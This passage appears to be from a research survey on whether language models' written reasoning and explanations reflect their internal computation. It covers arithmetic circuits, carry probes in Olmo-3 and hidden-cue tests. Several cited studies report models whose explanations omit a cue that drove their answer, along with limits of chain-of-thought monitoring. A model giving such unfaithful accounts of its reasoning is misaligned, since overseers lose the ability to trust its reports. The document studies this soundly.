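Arora and colleagues used a different method and found last-digit units in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, so these units are less likely to be an artefact of the imitation network. But Llama 3.1 8B is no newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they didn't ask it to explain its answers. The comparison between circuit and explanation still rests mainly on one sum in one 2024 model, and researchers do not seem to have repeated it on a newer model.

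An earlier study suggested that models add without following a method taught in school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for short arithmetic problems. By their measure, these parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

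Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one active neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to different properties of the numbers or the result, and each adds a little to the score of 158 until it has the highest score. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule, and they call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

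Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a more orderly structure. They identified MLP neurons sensitive to the units, tens or hundreds digit of a three-digit sum, then copied the activations of one group at a time from one problem into another. In their example, copying the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 changes only the last digit of the model's answer, from 578 to 573.

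The table shows how often a swap in an addition problem turned the answer into exactly the intended one.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are somewhat optimistic because they are for the selection threshold that worked best in each case. Most swaps in the largest model failed. The groups are also large. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them. Still, the probability moved mainly towards answers with only the intended digit changed, which suggests that the model handles the digits at least partly separately.

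Baeumel and colleagues ran an experiment much like the sharper test for 36 + 59. They copied the units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 = 12 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. If those neurons passed on the carry, the answer should have moved towards 582, but it moved mainly towards 572. Llama 3 8B therefore seems to handle carries outside the neurons that produce the last digit, whereas in column addition a single step, 7 + 5 = 12, gives both the last digit and the carry.

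The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group, so some heuristics may be parts of a digit circuit. However, they checked only a few neurons, and a heuristic for a range like 150 to 180 covers several tens digits.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes another candidate, a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. On a dial marked from 0 to 9, moving nine places forward from 6 lands on 5, which gives the last digit of 36 + 59 without a lookup table.

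So the same model family may add by many small rules, by separate digit circuits or by rotation, depending partly on the level at which researchers describe the computation. A list of methods taught in school would include none of these. The loss probe can only compare the descriptions researchers supply, so with that list it could not identify how these models add.

### Multiplication from stored digit products

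Nikankin and colleagues included multiplication only for products up to 1,000, and Baeumel and colleagues left it out. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied how a model with only two layers and four attention heads multiplies two four-digit numbers.

The researchers trained the model with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, each training example included written steps between the problem and the answer. For 12 × 34, these would be 48, 360 and their sum, 408. In each round of training, the researchers removed more of the steps, starting from the left, until only the problem and the answer remained. The model then got 100% of the problems right without writing any steps. A model of the same size trained only on problems and answers got less than 1% right, as did a larger one with 12 layers.

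Each digit of a product depends on many digits of the factors. Number the digits from the right, so that the factors are …a₁a₀ and …b₁b₀. For digit *k* of the product,

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from digit k − 1

The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 47 × 36 this gives:

| k | Digit products | Carry in | ĉₖ | Digit written | Carry out |
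|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The digits from bottom to top are 1,692.

Bai and colleagues found that the successful model splits this work between its two layers. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about their product at the current token position. When the model later produces a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the products needed for that digit. For k = 2, these products are a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, and the heads also retrieve the information needed to reconstruct ĉ₁.

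Several kinds of evidence support this account. The researchers changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured the effect on the score of each answer digit. In the successful model, every factor digit that should affect an answer digit did, while in the other model some of these effects were missing for the middle digits of the answer. Linear probes recovered ĉₖ much more accurately from the successful model. A model trained without any written steps, but with an extra penalty for failing to represent the running sum, learned to multiply perfectly.

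The last result shows that getting a small model to represent the running sum is enough for it to learn the task. The evidence that the model stores products comes mainly from the attention maps. Replacing one stored product with another and getting the predicted wrong answer would be stronger evidence.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes how Bai and colleagues frame the problem. It argues that the long-range links come from writing numbers in a line, and that a model with 321 parameters can multiply using only local steps if the digit products are laid out in a grid. This argument is about what multiplication requires, so it doesn't affect what Bai and colleagues found in the model they trained.

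Their model's method doesn't quite match any of the three strategies in the loss probe. It uses digit products and carries, as column multiplication does, but groups the products by their place in the answer instead of completing one row at a time. The steps in its training data were rows, so the computation it learned is organised differently from the written strategy it was trained on. Qwen3-VL is much larger and learned from general text and images, so it may well multiply in some other way. Attribution graphs might also miss part of a mechanism like this one, because they don't explain why attention goes where it does.

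*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test of whether written multiplication matches the internal computation, using three larger, general-purpose models. The researchers told the models to multiply two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and adding them, then altered one partial product and checked whether the final sum changed to match. They used the results to train a linear probe that predicts, from the activations just before the sum, whether the answer will depend on the written partial products.

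In 23.6% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 15.8% for Gemma 2 9B, the written rows added up to the stated answer, but the probe indicated that the answer hadn't come from them. In more than half of the cases for each model, the rows were consistent and the answer depended on them.

The size of the mismatch is uncertain. The probes' accuracy was 83% to 91% across the study's tasks, so errors could account for much of it. The researchers also counted every answer that didn't exactly follow the altered row as direct recall, which would include failed attempts to add the new numbers. Because the prompt dictated the method, the experiment can't show which strategy the models would have written without that instruction. But unlike the loss probe, the experiment tests whether the answer depends on the written steps.

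### Training models to describe their computations

If models explain themselves badly because they learned from people's explanations, they might do better after training on explanations of their own activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* with three kinds of question. The first is what kind of input activates a given feature (for example, "city names"). The second is whether the output changes, and to what, when activations from "Rome is the capital of" replace some of those for "Paris is the capital of", a technique called activation patching. The third is how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed from the prompt.

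The researchers obtained correct answers from interpretability tools or by running the experiments, then trained a copy of the model to predict them. The table gives scores out of 100 on new questions. For features, another language model rated how closely each description matched a reference. For the other two, an answer counted only if exactly right.

| Question | Trained copy of the same model | Different model, also trained | Same model, untrained |
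|---|---|---|---|
| What activates a feature | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Effect of patching activations | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The improvement over the untrained model is large, particularly for the last two questions, where the answers come from experiments. The reference descriptions of features are less reliable because an automated procedure wrote them. Untrained Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing it would change the answer in about half.

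Li and colleagues argue that models have privileged access to their own workings, since a trained copy usually explains a model better than a different model does. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this advantage to the architecture, because a different model has to learn to translate internal representations that a copy already uses. Consistent with this explanation, Llama 3.1 70B's score for describing features rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when Li and colleagues prepared it with a translation from the smaller model's activations. For checking a model's strategy, though, a description's accuracy matters more than its source.

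Each of the three questions is about a single feature, replacement or deletion, not a whole strategy. A description of how a model adds 36 and 59 would have to cover several features and how they combine. Even if a model could build that description from answers about patching, errors would accumulate. At 64% accuracy and with independent errors, it would get five answers in a row right only 11% of the time. Training a model to describe whole strategies would also require correct descriptions as training data, and the addition studies show how much work it takes to produce one.

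Training can also make a model's explanation more accurate by changing its computation. Hong and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for agreement between their written reasoning and the probe. In multiplication, agreement improved because the models' internal computation moved towards the steps they wrote, while the written rows stayed the same.

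## Carrying in Olmo-3: when written steps do the work

Working written before an answer can help produce it, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59, which came after the answer. A carry in the text can serve the same purpose as a carry in the activations. This is the most favorable situation for reading a model's method from what it writes.

### Written numbers as stored values

*State over Tokens* (2025) compares reasoning text to the state of a computer program, the stored values that the program needs to continue. These values don't record how they were computed. For example, a model might get the 1 in "carry 1" by adding two digits or by looking up their sum, and in either case it could use the 1 in the same way in the next column.

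Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this by editing the text. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to write out long multiplication digit by digit, and it was almost always right. A version trained to answer directly began to struggle with three-digit factors and failed completely on larger ones. The researchers then changed one number in the first model's working, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In 8,493 × 7, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, which gives a carry of 2. When they changed this carry to 4, the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, as expected if it adds the written carry to 9 × 7.

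They also removed words such as "carry" and "digit" from the training solutions, leaving only numbers and symbols, and the model still multiplied just as well. A strategy description consists entirely of that kind of text.

But the model didn't use every written number. In the row for 7,967 × 1,000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit in the working changed as expected, but the model still gave the original result for the row, apparently by copying 7,967 and adding zeros. Shortcuts like this were the most common reason edits failed. Because the model had trained on exactly this layout, the experiment shows that a model can calculate with written carries, but not how often ordinary chat models do.

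### Olmo-3 at three stages of training

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton studied written carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has released versions of the model from three successive stages of training. The fine-tuned model was trained to imitate example answers. The preference-trained model was then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and the final model was trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers.

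Dalton gave each model 384 addition problems with two-, four- and six-digit numbers, once asking for only the answer and once for a step-by-step solution. The table shows accuracy on the problems where the model finished both replies.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Problems compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 79.1% | 84.1% | 383 |
| Preference-trained | 83.3% | 80.8% | 312 |
| Final | 86.9% | 93.1% | 291 |

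Only the final model's gain is statistically significant, but the results don't establish that it gains more than the fine-tuned model. On the 290 problems where both models finished both replies, the final model gained 6.2 points and the fine-tuned model gained 2.4, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −2.1 to 9.7. The comparison also leaves out many hard problems, because the final model often reached the 2,048-token limit before finishing. It finished both replies on only 63 of the 128 six-digit problems.

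Olmo-3 can therefore do most of these additions without written steps, presumably with circuits like those in the previous section. When it writes the steps, its answer may or may not depend on them.

### Carries that a probe can find

Dalton first looked for carries in the activations by training linear probes on the fine-tuned and final models to detect whether a carry enters a given column. The table shows the probes' accuracy on new problems, averaged over layers. The table's second column shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common case.

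| Position in the text | Guessing | Fine-tuned model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Two-thirds through the reasoning | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Digits of the answer | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |

The probes were about equally accurate on both models, so the later training did not make carries noticeably easier to detect. They were not very accurate on either model, and two-thirds of the way through the reasoning they barely beat guessing. Part of that drop may be because this point falls in different columns in different problems.

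Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses carries. The units column produces a carry whenever its two digits add up to 10 or more. If the activations hold those digits as two separate numbers, a linear probe can add them itself and check whether the total exceeds 9.5. It would then detect every carry from the units column, even in a model that never computes one.

Dalton therefore tried to change the carry inside the model. In 2,345 + 1,238 = 3,583, for example, 5 + 8 = 13 carries a 1 into the tens column. If an intervention removed only that carry, the model should answer 3,573. Any other wrong answer would count as a failure.

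Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A second method, distributed alignment search, trains a program to find a part of the activations that swaps the carry when exchanged between two problems. On 64 new pairs of problems, it produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the fine-tuned model and eight pairs (12.5%) in the final one. The third method, activation patching, replaced the activations of the eight tokens just before the column calculation and never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

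These failures don't show that the model works without carries. As Dalton points out, the carry may be spread over many tokens and layers, or the interventions may have targeted the wrong places. The alignment search may also have failed because its prompt contained the finished columns with their carries written out, so the model could have reread the original carry from the text after the swap.

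### Swapping the reasoning between models

The experiments on the text gave clearer results. Dalton gave each of the three models the reasoning that each had written for 77 problems, and asked for the final answer. These were problems on which all three had finished a written solution, whether right or wrong. With the same reasoning, the three models did about equally well. All three did better with the final model's reasoning than with reasoning from either of the other two. The later training seems to have improved the reasoning Olmo-3 writes more than its ability to use the reasoning it is given.

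A related test on 100 two- and four-digit additions suggests why.

| Model that answers | No reasoning supplied | Fine-tuned model's reasoning | Final model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Final | 98% | 91% | 95% |

On these easier problems, supplying reasoning made both models slightly worse. The fine-tuned model's reasoning had led to the correct answer on 90 problems and the final model's on 97, and the accuracies in the table follow these numbers closely. The models apparently tended to give whatever answer the supplied reasoning led to.

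For ten problems, the fine-tuned model's reasoning led to a wrong answer, although both models answered correctly when given no reasoning. Given this reasoning, the fine-tuned model repeated the wrong answer all ten times, while the final model repeated it seven times and answered correctly three times. This is good evidence that the text affects the answer, since it can override a correct one. However, finished reasoning often contains the total, or all of its digits, so a model could copy the result without using any carry. Dalton acknowledges that the swaps can't distinguish copying from calculating.

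### Hiding a carry from later steps

To test individual steps, Dalton used attention suppression, which blocks attention to a chosen statement in every layer. The statement stays in the text, but later tokens can no longer use it directly.

One version of the experiment measured how much hiding a step changed the model's predictions for later tokens when the rest of the reasoning stayed fixed. Hiding a statement that adds a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", changed the predictions more in the preference-trained and final models than in the fine-tuned one. Hiding formatting or a repetition of the question had little effect in any of the models. Hiding a step mostly affected predictions for nearby steps. In the final model, it changed predictions for the next step by an average of 1.42 nats per token, but for steps at least eleven places later by only 0.02.

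In the other version, the model wrote its own continuation after the carry. Hiding only the statement that added the carry was only slightly more disruptive than hiding a random one. But the preceding statement usually contains the carry too, as in "Write down 0, carry over 1". When Dalton hid both statements, accuracy fell much further. All three models continued from reasoning written by the final model.

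| Model | Nothing hidden | Two random statements hidden | Both carry statements hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| Preference-trained | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

Olmo-3 seems to depend on its written carries, though any one mention may be dispensable. The experiment doesn't show that this dependence grew during training. The final model lost 25 points more with the carry statements hidden than with the random ones hidden, while the fine-tuned model lost 32 points more. The sample is also small. All the percentages are multiples of 1/28, so they probably come from 28 problems, each worth 3.6 points.

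Hiding the two statements also changed digits in other columns and made some models less likely to finish their replies normally, so the missing carry may account for only part of the damage. Editing a written carry from 1 to 0, as Zhu and colleagues did in multiplication, would be a more precise test, because a model that relies on the written carry should then give a particular wrong answer.

### Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think

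A model could also find the answer first and then write steps that lead to it. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) call this "think-to-talk", and call working out the answer while writing "talk-to-think". They used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", for which the model writes B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + 5, A = 6. They trained a separate linear probe for every token position and layer to find when the values of A and B become detectable.

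In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the written steps identified B in 50.5% of problems and A in 17.9%. During the written steps, both figures reached 100%, and each value became reliably detectable only shortly before the model wrote it. The other eight models showed much the same pattern. When the researchers added a variable C that the answer didn't require, no probe identified its value more than 44% of the time.

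They then used activation patching to test which activations the answer depended on. When they replaced the activations for the written steps with those from a problem with different numbers, the final answer could change to that problem's answer. Replacing the activations for "B = 2 + 3" in the question had almost no effect. Each result depended mainly on the latest written step that contained the necessary numbers. This resembles the local effects in Olmo-3.

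The published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the written steps are faithful to the final answer in this controlled setting. Three examples in the prompt showed the model which steps to write, so the experiment doesn't show which strategy it would have used without them. The researchers also picked problems that should require several steps, and on easier ones a model may reach its answer before the reasoning ends.

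Written steps may not be the only way to reach the answer either. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) changed a single activation vector in Llama 3.1 8B just before it answered. Across 25 tasks, this raised accuracy from 46% to 85%. Full written reasoning reached 69% and took about ten times as many tokens. But they built the new vector for each question from the model's own reasoning on that question, using the answer key to select the helpful parts, so the vector may have contained most of the solution. When they averaged the vectors over all the questions in a task, the gain disappeared.

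### Steps that only look important

Even if an answer depends on some of the written steps, a reader may not be able to tell which ones. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the same final answer:

advantage = p(same answer | text including the step) − p(same answer | text before the step)

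They estimated each probability by letting the model finish the solution 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that it might have made one in the coordinates of point A. The first remark left the chance of the final answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%, even though the two look equally important.

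Such steps are rare. In Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than ten points. Du and colleagues trained other language models to find these steps from the text and checked the 0.5% of steps that each model ranked highest. Of these, 55–60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, but only 8–16% were in correct solutions, where repeating the measurement would have reached about 72%.

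In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) instead counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. They removed as many steps as they could from correct solutions to mathematics problems. When they chose the steps using measurements from inside the model, 18–31% of the steps remained. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them from the text, 31–43% remained, which was worse than removing steps in random order, though the random method had the advantage of being able to try every step. Probes on the activations distinguished important from removable steps at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for Gemini and 50% expected by chance. The labels came from the method based on the model's internals, which could favour the probes, so the researchers also ran a check with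 other labels.

A step can have no advantage, or be removable, and still be part of the calculation, so neither study shows that models ignore written carries. Suppose a model adding 36 and 59 always writes "carry 1" after 6 + 9 = 15. The step has an advantage of zero because the model was certain to write it. The step is also removable if the model can work out the carry from the 15. But if changing the 1 to a 2 makes the model answer 105, the model used the written carry. Du and colleagues make a similar point about logic problems, where a necessary step has no advantage if the model always gets it right.

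### Likelihood and dependence

A loss measures how much a model expects a text. To find out whether the answer depends on the text, a researcher has to change the text and look at what follows. For a problem *c*, a piece of text *s* and an altered version *s′*, the two quantities are

expectation: p(s | c)

dependence: the difference between p(answer | c, s) and p(answer | c, s′)

A step's likelihood doesn't determine how much it affects the answer. The "carry 1" in the last example is almost certain to appear, and the answer depends on it. A stock phrase such as "Let me solve this step by step" may be just as likely but have no effect on the answer. In Olmo-3, hiding a step near the end of the reasoning often changed the model's distribution over possible answers. On average, it didn't lower the probability of the answer already in the text, so tracking only that probability would have missed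 the effect.

Worked steps contain values that later steps can use, so a researcher can alter a partial product and check whether the total changes to match, as Hong and colleagues did. That test cannot be applied to the description "Decomposition: split one factor into place-value parts", because it contains no number for a later step to use. The model may follow the description or ignore it and multiply in columns, and its loss on the description would be the same either way.

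A low loss on a worked step doesn't establish dependence either, since Qwen3-VL favoured correct steps whichever strategy they came from.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes comparing a model's direct answer with its answers after four kinds of text: its own reasoning, correct reasoning from elsewhere, the same reasoning with one small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. Irrelevant text would also be a useful control for strategy descriptions. If Qwen3-VL chose columns equally often after a description of decomposition and after an unrelated sentence of the same length, the description would have no detectable influence on the model's written strategy, no matter how low the description's loss was.

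## Hidden cues: explanations that leave out a known cause

Editing a written step shows whether the answer depends on that step, but it can't reveal a cause that the text never mentions. To measure how often models leave out a cause, researchers introduce one themselves by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the cue presumably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the model's text mentions the cue. This check is rarely possible for multiplication, because nobody has an independent record of how the model got the product.

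### From biased prompts to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and these changed models' answers without appearing in the chains of thought. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this is evidence against the simple picture in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

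In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the chain of thought as acknowledging reliance on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

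These rates depend heavily on the judge. Young used a second method, which accepted any chain containing a telltale phrase such as "the professor said" and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claimed to be | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
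| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. The two methods differ in how they treat a chain that mentions the professor and then gives other reasons for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh of the 12 models by the first method and first by the second, although Young writes that the relative rankings are stable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude as the judge, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

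How often the hint is mentioned also depends on which text the researcher reads. In a rougher keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short reply would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Explanations after the answer

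Young tested chains of thought, while Arshia Eftekharizadeh's *What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026) tested explanations that models gave after answering, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one.

The test used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. Each question began with "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. The prompt for the explanation then gave X as the model's answer and ended with "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Eftekharizadeh turned off the Qwen models' thinking mode so that they would explain an answer instead of working one out.

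| Model | Rise in choosing the named option (percentage points) | Explanations that mention the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.7 | 1.37% |

The cue was clearly a major cause of the answers, but the explanations almost never cited it as one. Even the 6.43% for Qwen3-8B probably overstates how often its explanations did so. The model mentioned the expert in 16.7% of explanations when it had not followed the cue, often to disagree with the expert, but in only 3.1% when it had followed it.

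The explanations were at most 48 tokens long, and longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often. When the model had resisted the cue, the prompt also asked it to justify an answer it hadn't chosen. These rates aren't directly comparable with Young's, because a model that already has an answer can argue for it from the question, and because these four models are much smaller than most that Young tested.

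### Four claims about a cause

If an explanation doesn't mention the expert, the computation that produced it may have ignored the cue or used it without naming it. The text is the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh looked at the activations and separated four claims that are easy to confuse:

present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used

The cue is *present* if we can tell from the activations which option the expert named. It is *attributed* if a few components of the model account for most of the cue's measured effect on the explanation. It is *perturbable* if copying in activations from the run that produced the answer changes the explanation. It is *causally used* only if replacing "the expert named B" with "the expert named D" inside the model moves the explanation towards what it would be if the expert had named D, and does so more than a comparable edit that carries no information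 about the cue.

The cue was easy to find in the activations. A linear model fitted on other questions explained 94% to 97% of the variation in how the activations changed when the cue named a different option. This is expected because the cue is in the prompt. The fit was best in the second and third layers, where the activations are still close to the input.

The evidence for the next two claims weakened under further tests. In Qwen3-1.7B, the 24 most important components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as similar components chosen at random, but on a separate set of questions the ratio fell to 1.85, below the 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had required in advance. Copying activations from the answer run moved the model's predictions by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself, but copying them from a run with a different cue moved the predictions by 0.189.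 The activations had gone to the wrong token positions. After Eftekharizadeh corrected this, which cue the source run contained made no detectable difference.

### The scrambled-label control

To test causal use, Eftekharizadeh recorded how the activations changed when the cue switched from one option to another, and used many such changes to estimate a direction for each pair of options, such as B to D. Eftekharizadeh then removed the part of the activations along this direction and measured how far the model's predictions for the explanation's first word moved towards those it makes when the expert names D.

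Removing the cue direction had its largest effect in Llama 3.2 3B. This effect was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, but it was statistically clear and larger than the effect of removing random directions with the same overall statistics as the activations.

The stricter control repeated the whole fitting procedure on the same data with scrambled labels. For each question, Eftekharizadeh shuffled the names of the options, so that a change from B to D might count as A to C in one question and E to B in another. Removing the resulting "B to D" direction changed the activations by about as much as removing the original one, and it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the apparent effect therefore didn't depend on the correct direction for that pair of options.

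This control may be a little too strict, though, because removing a scrambled direction probably also removes some information about the cue. The scrambled directions are still mixtures of real changes in the cue, and the option labels explain about 95% of the variation in those changes. The result is strong evidence against an effect specific to B and D, but weaker evidence against any use of the cue.

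The fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed the test when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component along the cue direction instead of removing it. The effect was about 0.05% as large as the effect of changing the cue. The edit was also roughly three times as large as the scrambled control edit and twelve times as large as the random one, which could explain the difference. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments don't establish causal use, since the cue might act by a route they didn't test.

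### One explanation scored under two cues

Eftekharizadeh also used likelihood. For a fixed explanation *t*, written after the expert had named B, the score is

z(t) = log P(t | expert names D) − log P(t | expert names B)

Suppose the explanation has a log-probability of −40 when the expert names B and −42 when the expert names D. Then z is −2, and the text is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely when the expert names B. Because the text is the same under both cues, the effects of its length and wording largely cancel, as they would if the loss probe compared one description across problems.

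A score like this can show that the cue affects the probabilities the model assigns to different explanations, even ones that never mention an expert, but it doesn't show how. The answer being explained stays the same, so when the cue changes from B to D, the expert goes from agreeing with that answer to disagreeing with it. That disagreement alone could make a confident explanation less likely.

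The score was also insensitive to the edits inside the model. The models always chose the most probable token, so a small shift in probabilities usually left the explanation unchanged. In one run with Qwen3-1.7B, the measured effect was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 cases, although the probabilities of the first word had shifted in many of those 1,126.

### The same control for a strategy

A researcher can apply the scrambling idea to anything that is supposed to reveal a model's strategy, including the loss probe. Suppose the probe picks a strategy for each problem, and the researcher also identifies the written strategy in the model's free solution. The match rate is the share of problems on which the two agree. Shuffling the written strategies among the problems breaks the link between each pick and its own solution but leaves every strategy as common as before. On average, the match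 rate after shuffling is

Σ p(h) × q(h), summed over all strategies *h*

where p(h) is the share of free solutions that use strategy *h* and q(h) is the share of problems for which the probe picks it. Only the part of the real match rate above this sum is evidence that the probe responds to the strategy used on a particular problem.

Suppose a model decomposes 70% of problems, uses columns for 20% and rounds for 10%. The loss probe picks decomposition for 90% and each of the others for 5%. Shuffling would give a match rate of 0.63 + 0.01 + 0.005, or 64.5%, so a real match rate of 66% would be only 1.5 points better. The control also needs problems that the model solves with different strategies. If the model decomposed everything, shuffling would change nothing and even a perfect probe would show no advantage.

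Matching predictions still wouldn't establish causal use. For that, the researcher could sample many solutions to each problem and fit a direction in the activations that separates decompositions from column solutions. Editing the activations along this direction should then change which strategy the model writes. For the control, the researcher would refit the direction after shuffling the labels among solutions to the same problem:

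specific effect = change from the strategy direction − change from the scrambled direction

Shuffling within each problem matters because some problems are solved by decomposition more often than others. Each problem keeps the same proportion of decompositions, so the scrambled direction still reflects which numbers go with which strategy and loses only what distinguishes one solution to 47 × 36 from another. Runs on the same prompt have the same activations until the sampled texts diverge, so the activations would have to come from after the first few words but before the arithmetic reveals the strategy. The two edits should also be equally large, given what happened with Llama 3.2 1B.

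### What an omission leaves intact

A chain of thought that leaves out a cue may still be accurate about everything else. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, even though any short text has to leave out most of what happened in the model.

They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the chains that followed a hint didn't mention it. When they replaced these chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with one kind of hint. So the text sometimes affected the answer even though it omitted the hint, but this doesn't show that the text described the reasons correctly. A further analysis found that chains that never mention the hint can still carry part of its influence to the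 answer, for instance by arguing for the hinted option.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, when the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 chains. They take this to suggest that many omissions reflect limited space. But if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time. The result shows that the model can mention the professor, but that is little help to someone reading a single chain. Extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or visual markers.

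The argument about incompleteness is stronger for multiplication strategies. Suppose a prompt says that a professor likes decomposition, and the model writes 1,440 + 252 = 1,692 without mentioning the professor. The model has left out why it chose decomposition, but it may still have added those partial products. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) adopts a similar distinction between *influence* (why a model gave an answer) and *process* (the steps it took). A strategy is a process, but cue experiments mostly test influence.

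### When the model needs the reasoning

A model can easily use a hint such as a professor's opinion without writing anything. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains why models had failed to mention hints in earlier work. If a model can find its answer without a chain of thought, the chain may just rationalise that answer, but they argued that the text is much more informative when the model needs the chain to find its answer.

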